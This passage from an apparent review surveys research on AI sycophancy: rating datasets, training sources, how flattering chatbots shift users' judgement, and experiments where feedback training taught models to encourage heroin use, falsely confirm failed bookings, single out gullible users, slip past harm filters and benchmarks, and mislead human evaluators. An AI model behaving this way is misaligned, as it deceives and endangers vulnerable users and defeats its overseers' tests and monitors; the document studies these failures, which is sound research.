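Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled the user's claims as well as the replies, so they could separate deserved agreement from sycophancy. They graded 41,783 instances from three datasets. The first comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies, usually from two different models. In the second, HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves. In the third, Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies so that researchers could study differences in values.

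A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the replies. It identified the claims in the user's message and labelled each one, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable. It then placed the reply on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from a strong challenge, through neutral, to explicit validation. Together, the two labels show whether the agreement was appropriate. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as an error, as does validating an invalid one.

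To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 replies separately, discussed their disagreements and then settled their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 replies. In all 24 mismatches, it labelled the reply sycophantic and the majority did not, so it probably overstates how common sycophancy is. On another 99 examples, it matched the label five experts had agreed on in 92 cases.

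The team repeated the grading with two other language models. Any two of the three graders agreed on which reply was more agreeable, or that the two were equal, for only 54–61% of pairs, but a preference for agreeable replies appeared in every dataset with all three graders. If the grading errors are mostly random, the true preference is stronger than the measured one.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap (percentage points) |
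|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often large where agreement was appropriate. What happened when the user was wrong depended on the dataset, as these gaps for particular kinds of claim show:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
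|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured the more agreeable reply, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Some of these figures may be imprecise, because the researchers reported every category with more than 100 comparisons. With close to 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be roughly 14 points either way. The Chatbot Arena figure would still be clearly positive, but the Community Alignment figure of −2.3 could easily be zero.

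People generally preferred agreeable replies more strongly when the user seemed closed to criticism. In Chatbot Arena, when users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the gap was −3.5. In all three datasets, the preferred reply was also less likely than its rival to challenge a valid claim inappropriately. A company that penalised all agreement would therefore work against a preference that is often reasonable.

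Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ because they put people in different roles. A Chatbot Arena user picks a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator takes part in a study about values and may judge more deliberately. A larger share of the claims in Community Alignment are also about morals and the self. Community Alignment's gap was still small (+0.7) among English-language examples alone, so language does not explain it. The explanation based on roles is untested, because nobody gave the same replies to people in each role. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is closest to feedback from a deployed chatbot, and its users rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims the most.

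### Sources of sycophancy other than ratings

A model can become sycophantic before anyone rates its replies. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, using versions their developers had saved after each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measured giving up correct answers under pressure, agreeing with users' opinions, and social sycophancy as Cheng and colleagues define it. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after training on preference data. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

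This is the most direct evidence against treating ratings as the main cause, but it doesn't rule them out. Other language models, already trained on preferences, wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so earlier ratings may have reached the new models through text they learned to imitate. The preference data also leaned towards sycophancy. In all three model families, the chosen replies scored higher on average than the rejected ones on a measure of sycophancy that Yang and colleagues derived from the models' internal activity.

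Automated judges are another possible source of sycophancy. Developers often have a language model score replies against written instructions, which avoids the cost of human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write such instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They did not mention sycophancy in their request, but the model's instructions for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

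They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. For each value, they compared a judge that emphasised it with a judge that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models gave sycophantic replies 39.9% of the time when the judge emphasised the value and 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. This difference of 2.95 points had grown from 0.34 points at step 10, and it went in the same direction for all 20 values. A neutral judge produced a rate of 37.9%, so emphasising a value added about two points. The researchers had chosen values likely to reward agreement. When they picked 20 at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that a badly specified judge can cause sycophancy, but it did not measure how often companies use such judges.

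Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each designed to elicit unwarranted agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message raised the rate of sycophancy by 6.97 points on average. The rate rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced sycophancy.

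Real profiles are usually sparser than these invented ones, so the effect may be smaller. But a company that launched a memory feature and a newly trained model together could easily blame its users' ratings for a problem the stored profiles caused.

### Whether a weak preference is enough

Human feedback can reward sycophancy even when the average gap is small, because the average includes many pairs that cannot teach a reward model anything about sycophancy. In 80–87% of the pairs that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, either both replies were sycophantic or neither was. Their overall gap for sycophancy was therefore tiny, at 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Where exactly one reply was sycophantic, their figures imply that people preferred it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

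The example above used a 55% preference, and training with λ at 0.1 raised agreement with a false belief from 20% to 65%. A weak preference can therefore be enough to make a model more sycophantic, provided that the reward model learns it accurately and the penalty is light. A 50% preference gives training nothing to amplify. The effect of training on ratings may thus depend on where the ratings come from, and an average over several datasets would hide the differences between sources.

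The example probably overstates the effect in practice, because it gives every agreeing reply the same lead. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, and training on those prompts would reduce sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' small and inconsistent effects are consistent with a mixture of prompts that raise sycophancy and prompts that reduce it. But their models went through the preference stage only once, so the results do not show what happens when a company repeats that stage with fresh user feedback.

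Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on the preference data they graded, and the labels alone do not show how such a model would behave. People may reward agreement mainly when the user is right, but a reward model can learn that pattern only if it can detect when the user is right. Otherwise it may give the same bonus to every agreeable reply. The researchers themselves say that a model could learn from a dataset full of valid claims that agreement earns reward in general.

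The labels also don't show why people chose as they did. Replies that agree may also be longer, clearer or from a better model, and the gaps in the tables are not adjusted for these differences. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for the 23 features they measured, but people may have responded to features the study didn't measure. All these choices are between replies that earlier models wrote, and a newly trained model may agree in more persuasive ways that no rater in the dataset saw.

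## Whether models change the people who rate them

A single conversation with a flattering chatbot can leave people more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to mend it. They also rate the conversation more highly than people who talk to a critical chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. This matters for training because the replies have already shifted the judgement of the people rating them. Other researchers found weaker or opposite effects when they compared flattering models with neutral ones or with no model, and the longest of these experiments lasted three weeks.

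### What one conversation does to a person's judgement

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster in this set to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

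The human comparison came from strangers, who may be harsher than friends. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), a reply to a letter in *Science*, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. The researchers chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider.

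In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table gives the difference between people who received endorsement and those who received criticism.

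| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, the 25% amounts to about one point on a seven-point scale. Neither a warmer tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. When writing to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

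These experiments had no neutral condition, so the gap could come from criticism making people contrite as well as from flattery making them stubborn. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants often took one as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, with a second model removing leftover validation from its replies. Among 1,099 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Both results can be right, since blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, but they suggest that criticism accounts for a good part of the gap.

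Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to the decision. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet among people who started on opposite sides, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

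Their explanation is that even slanted advice contains information. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. When the researchers instructed it to flatter more, people no longer moved closer together, but they did not move apart. A chatbot's advice may contain less information when it concerns a quarrel, since its only source on the quarrel is the user. But the convergence was about as large for moral decisions as for others, so the subject matter may not explain the difference from Cheng and colleagues' results.

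Evidence on beliefs is similarly mixed. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret the results as showing that standard models had no effect on attitudes, but that models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge sometimes shifted them.

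### Why a rating given afterwards is a poor measure

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. A company that saw only these ratings would conclude that the flattering model gave better advice.

Suppose a chatbot persuades a user that they owe a friend no apology, and the user clicks thumbs-up. The user would have to doubt the advice to rate it lower, and the conversation has just removed that doubt. They also rate the advice before the friend has reacted. The friend, who may suffer much of the harm, never rates anything. Collecting more ratings like this would not help, because they would all contain the same error.

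Users can also mistake agreement for impartiality. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Stanford University's account of the research (2026) suggests that people miss the flattery because models rarely tell users outright that they are right. For example, one user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, and the model answered that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

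Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared ratings with a separate measure of reliability. They instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, one to flatter gently and one to flatter heavily, and they gave a fourth, default version no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers to factual questions. By the end, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the heavily flattering version 9%.

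Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default by about 0.8 points for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. The heavy flatterer's ratings did not differ significantly from the default's, even though it had given up nearly all its correct answers in the other test. The policy discussions had no correct answers, so participants were not knowingly choosing errors. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

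The four versions also had similar effects on people's opinions and work, even though people rated some versions higher than others. About 37% of discussions ended with some change of opinion, with no significant difference between versions. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's advice, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly either. The number of messages people exchanged with the chatbot did not differ, so a company that measured only the length of conversations would not have detected people's preferences.

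When people can compare styles directly, the preference for flattery is stronger than the 50–58% found in the rating datasets. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then asked which they would most like to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6% of the votes. If the other two split the rest evenly, the formula used for selection among several options implies that people would choose the flattering chatbot over either of the others about 71% of the time. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. These chatbots differed more than two ordinary replies do, so 71% is probably too high for everyday use.

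### How people pick up a system's bias

Repeated exposure to a system's answers can also change how people judge things before they see its next answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 people look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judge whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and its output was "sad" 65% of the time.

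Another 50 people then did the same task. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. Their first answers show what they had learned from earlier trials, because they had not yet seen the classifier's answer for that group of faces. They answered "sad" 50% of the time before the exposure, and their first answers were "sad" 61% of the time in the last of six blocks of trials. People who saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

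The classifier enlarged the bias, and participants then absorbed most of the enlarged bias. The experiment does not show a bias that keeps growing, because participants did not become more biased than the classifier and nobody trained a new classifier on their shifted answers. When participants believed the classifier's answers came from a person, they still picked up the bias, but less of it.

The classifier enlarged the bias because its training labels were noisy, and user feedback is noisy too. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on random labels with a slight bias towards "sad", it labelled every group sad. If nothing in a picture predicts its label, the best guess is always the more common label. When they used accurate labels with the same slight bias, the classifier reproduced the bias without enlarging it. A reward model gives graded scores, so it can represent a 53% preference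 as 53%, although reinforcement learning may then enlarge it.

People can learn accuracy from a system in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated the share of dots moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased algorithm shifted their estimates in the direction of its bias. The two algorithms had equally large effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Users may therefore misjudge how much a biased system has changed them.

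A third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for financial managers, it showed white men in 85% of its pictures. After seeing such pictures, people chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. All these systems are much simpler than a current chatbot, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects last.

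### Writing assistants and shared vocabulary

Writing assistants can influence their users' views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020, so the effect may differ in size with current products.

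An assistant can also make texts more alike without changing the people who use it. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more similar. The increase came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone. A company that trained on the finished essays would therefore be training on less varied text.

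Wei and colleagues assume in their equations that users' tastes follow the model, and they cite research on writing assistants to justify this. The experiments support the assumption only indirectly, because neither measured how people rated replies afterwards. A person who adopts an assistant's view of social media might not start to prefer replies that share it.

Outside the laboratory, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in academic talks on YouTube after ChatGPT's release. Speakers may have picked up the words from ChatGPT. But some may have been reading scripts it helped to write, in which case their own vocabulary need not have changed. Others may have picked up the words from colleagues or from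 a fashion that was already under way.

Everyday phrases are weaker evidence. Communications of the ACM reports that "sounds good" and "let me check and get back to you" increasingly appear in daily conversation because of chatbots and predictive text. People used both phrases long before chatbots existed, so attributing a rise to these tools would require a comparison with people who do not use them.

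In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the reinforced beliefs, until diversity falls. They looked for signs of this whole feedback loop in WildChat, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations, and found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after OpenAI released new versions of its models.

The drops fit the hypothesis, but they also have simpler explanations. A new version can attract different users or encourage different tasks, and a few people running automated requests can change the average in a public log. A sudden drop on release also looks more like users reacting immediately to a changed product than like their tastes shifting gradually. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people on the same kinds of task across several releases and compare them with a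 group that stayed on the old version.

### Users who notice flattery and dislike it

Some users recognise flattery and resent it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, from the second half of 2025. Users described testing the chatbot with deliberately bad business ideas, comparing its answers with those of other models, and rephrasing a question to see whether it reversed itself. Many found the praise at the start of its answers irritating, and some wrote instructions to suppress it.

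Others wanted the affirmation, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so their data cannot show how common either attitude is among users in general.

Users annoyed by a chatbot's flattery may tell it to be blunt, or move to a competitor, without ever clicking thumbs-down, so their annoyance may not reach the training data. If the people who dislike flattery are the most likely to leave, the ratings from those who stay will favour it more.

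Experiments give better evidence that people want only so much flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the default one, without being told which was which. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, extra flattery did not raise ratings above the default's. Both defaults were already sycophantic, so people seem to prefer an agreeable chatbot to a neutral or critical one, but not to want ever more agreement. Training on such ratings would make a blunt model more agreeable but would do little to make an already agreeable one more so.

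Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Ratings could still be pushing models towards sycophancy, because companies also work to reduce it and the two effects may cancel out.

Experience with AI may also protect people. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect a slant allow for it, so flattery misleads them only when there is more of it than they are used to. The difference could also arise because people who are good at getting information from chatbots use them more.

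### Three weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, often when they were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

People with the flattering chatbot came closer than the neutral group to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family as a source of advice. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people. They did not become significantly less humble about their opinions or more inclined to think themselves better than average. These average effects are small but could still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of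 users.

The changes in people's reactions from session to session are the most relevant result for training on feedback. People with the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling rose faster than in the neutral group. No other reaction rose over the three weeks, including how helpful people found the conversations. Growing attachment could still have raised the helpfulness ratings while fading novelty lowered them, leaving them steady overall.

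Ibrahim and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4o, cleared its memory after each conversation and did not train it on anyone's reactions. Months of retraining on users' reactions could have a larger effect, if each release adapted to tastes that the previous one had shaped, or a smaller one, if users learned to discount the flattery.

A company could test this by randomly assigning users to two groups. The first would get successive releases trained on its own ratings, and the second would get releases trained on ratings from people outside the trial. Both groups would rate the same fixed set of replies at the start and again several months later. If the first group's ratings shifted further towards favouring flattery than the second group's, retraining on their feedback would have changed the raters as well as the model. None of the experiments described here included such a test.

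## Controlled experiments in training on flawed feedback

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users. The chatbot had almost always behaved safely, but after a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and confirming bookings it had failed to make. Many of the simulated users were built to reward such replies, so the experiment tests how training on flawed feedback changes a model but cannot measure how much real feedback is flawed.

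### Four settings with simulated users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already given safety training. In each round, the current model held thousands of short conversations with simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from the users' point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on both groups with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization and repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings levelled off. No opening message appeared twice in a run, so the model could not raise its ratings by memorising particular conversations.

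| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Support for acting on the urge | Encourage the act, leave out its harms and sometimes explain how to carry it out |
| Travel, restaurant and event bookings, where the booking system always failed | Replies that did not mention the failure | Claim success, cast doubt on the plan or carry on as if nothing had happened |
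| Advice on a risky action the user was unsure about | A good experience after taking the risk | Play down the harms, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement with the view implied by the question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost every conversation, apart from some of its advice on risky actions and its answers to political questions, which were already sycophantic. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy-style conversation, a chef who had survived a heroin overdose was nervous about a restaurant critic's visit, and the trained model called a small dose "a great idea".

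In the booking conversations, users could not see that the attempt to book had failed. The error message often included an instruction not to give false information, but the trained model still congratulated a couple on a restaurant reservation that had not been made. A user who believes the claim has good reason to click thumbs-up.

When the chatbot advised on risky actions, a language model estimated how likely the user was to take the risk. Users who took it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot could get better ratings indirectly, by changing what the user did. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of the medication that prevents organ rejection would not make "a huge difference". The researchers accept that this setting is unrealistic, because risky actions do not consistently turn out well.

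The results do not depend on one model or one training method. Williams and colleagues also trained Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that imitated only the best-rated conversations had similar effects, though more slowly and less reliably. Some habits also carried over between settings. For example, a model trained only on risky advice also consistently lied about bookings.

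### Targeting a small minority

In the runs described so far, every user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, because many people would rate honest help more highly. Further runs therefore used two groups of simulated users. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the model encouraged them to act on a harmful urge, and the others gave high ratings for appropriate help. The model also received notes about each user, much like a commercial assistant's stored memories. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

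When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful urges, while it treated the other 98% much as it had before training. In one example, two versions of a restaurant owner sent the same message asking for help after he had shouted at a cook and snapped at his wife. The model offered to explore the causes of the first man's anger. The notes on the second man described him as easily led, and the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

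The model earns the highest total rating by giving each group what that group rewards. If it can tell the groups apart, good feedback from the majority doesn't correct its behaviour towards the minority. This risk is greater with user feedback than with annotator feedback, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply. From annotators' ratings, it can learn tactics that work on annotators in general, but not tactics tailored to one person.

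Follow-up runs, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, tested how clearly the two groups had to differ for the model to target the gameable ones. The model learned to do so even when the only sign was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. It learned faster from colours than from notes about gullibility, perhaps because describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. When both groups opened with identical messages and the model had no notes, it had to work out the user's type from the conversation. In this setup, it gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

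Such mistakes would matter more if gameable users were rare. Suppose a sign appears in 75% of gameable users' conversations and 20% of everyone else's. If half of all users are gameable, a user who shows the sign has a 79% chance of being gameable. If only 2% are, the chance is about 7%, so a model that acted on the sign would usually be wrong about the user and lose approval. The 2% result therefore depends on signs as clear as the notes in the experiment.

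### Why average measures miss the harm

Harm to a small group barely changes an average across all users. If a model gives harmful replies to 80% of a group that makes up 2% of users, only 1.6% of all users are affected. On average, a developer who reads 100 random conversations would find two from that group, with a 13% chance of finding none. Average ratings will rise, because the affected users like the replies.

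A further weakness of standard tests is that their questions contain none of the signs that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on their trained models. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions, and the second measures how much the model's comments on a piece of work depend on what the user says about it. The toxicity test counts the prompts for which at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

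| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-style talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-style talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Two of the three test scores worsened, rising by half, when all users in the therapy-style conversations were gameable. But the model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The booking model's scores did not change, and the model that gave risky advice appeared less sycophantic than before.

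Developers could make the tests more sensitive by adding users' stored profiles to the questions. In a discussion below *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a post about the experiments, one participant suggests that regular tests with every user's profile could be cheap enough to run, but warns that they would probably miss some of the harmful behaviour.

A monitor that checked a model's written reasoning only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases. When the researchers asked a trained model to explain its aims before replying, it occasionally described a plan to exploit the user's dependence, but far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. According to the notes in one test, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this person. Only one of 20 responses advised against taking it, and another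 included the line "The doctors are wrong, and I am right". The prompt pressed the model unusually hard to justify itself, so its reasoning in ordinary use might look different.

### Remedies that helped little or backfired

Mixing safety data into every round of training did little to reduce the harm. The data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset focused on safety. Even when such data made up 75% of the training material, the model learned to encourage harmful urges. Yet its test scores improved, with sycophancy in answers falling from 0.14 before training to 0.06 and toxicity from 0.12 to 0.04. A company that relied on these tests would have concluded that the model was safer than the original.

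This seems to conflict with the mathematical models of retraining, in which reference data held flattery close to its starting level. A likely explanation is that those models treat all requests alike, whereas a chatbot can behave differently with different requests. The chatbot learned to behave well on the kinds of request in the safety data, while users' ratings still rewarded harm in the therapy-style conversations. Reference data may therefore need to cover the same situations as the feedback they are meant to counteract.

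The second remedy was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict limit. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and their benefits did not add up when they were combined.

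Filtering failed in two ways. In the booking and risky-advice conversations, the judge often missed subtle manipulation. It had access to the failed booking attempts, and its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deception. This stopped the model from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. When the ticket system for a film festival failed, the model told the user that watching several subtitled films could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer. The user would probably have discovered a false booking eventually, but might never notice this kind of steering. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the research, Carroll compared the problem to whack-a-mole. Removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive in place, so a subtler form can take over.

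In the therapy-style and political conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the model became harmful anyway. The researchers suggest that it extrapolated from small differences among the examples that remained. Suppose the judge accepts only replies with a harm level of 1 or 2 out of 5, and users consistently rate level 2 above level 1. Training then favours the more harmful of the accepted replies, and the model may go on to produce replies at levels 3 and 4. A more capable judge than GPT-4o-mini might catch more of the subtle steering in the booking conversations, but it would not solve this problem, because the judge made no mistake about any single conversation.

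### Whether the simulated users were realistic

One objection is that the researchers built the result into their simulated users. In conversations about overspending, for example, they told the simulator that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. A model trained to please such users will encourage them.

Williams and colleagues reply that only a few real users need to behave this way, because the model can learn to single them out. They also argue that the number of such users may matter more than their share. If a product collects a million ratings and one in 1,000 rewards a harmful reply, the training data contain about 1,000 such examples. The researchers expect some feedback of this kind because people like validation, they rate advice before its consequences appear, they cannot see everything a chatbot does, and a few may deliberately encourage bad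 behaviour.

The objection is weakest for the booking conversations. Real bookings rarely fail every time, but even sensible users often can't immediately check whether an assistant has done what it claims. Chatbots can also game real users' feedback, as Meta found when its chatbot began getting hearts for affectionate goodbyes.

The reply is evidence that training can teach a model to target users who reward harmful replies, if the model can recognise them. It does not show how many people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement to take heroin, or how often a deployed model would learn to offer it. The simulated feedback was also cleaner than a company's data. An eighth of all conversations were selected for training using detailed scores, whereas real users rate few messages and often click carelessly. Such noise could hide a pattern that only 2% of users share.

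The researchers also note that the best-known incidents of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One of these platforms belongs to Chai Research, which had described training its chatbots for engagement. The pattern fits the experiments, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people, which would make such incidents more common there whatever the training method.

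Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real users, because releasing them repeatedly would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cite research on paid evaluators as supporting evidence.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate, even when the rewards aren't designed to encourage deception. They compared small models before and after training on two tasks with known correct answers, and had real people judge the results.

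In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. One version learned from a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments. Another learned from a reward model trained on users' choices in Chatbot Arena. The second task was programming. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

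For the evaluation, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and ten students had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements. The table compares their judgements of the models before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
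| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The evaluators had an error rate of 58.5% on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. They had not become less careful, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests. In all three groups, most individual evaluators made more errors than before.

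The trained models produced more convincing evidence for wrong answers, some of it invented, and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests, which the models had never seen. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of it, but its error was easier to find.

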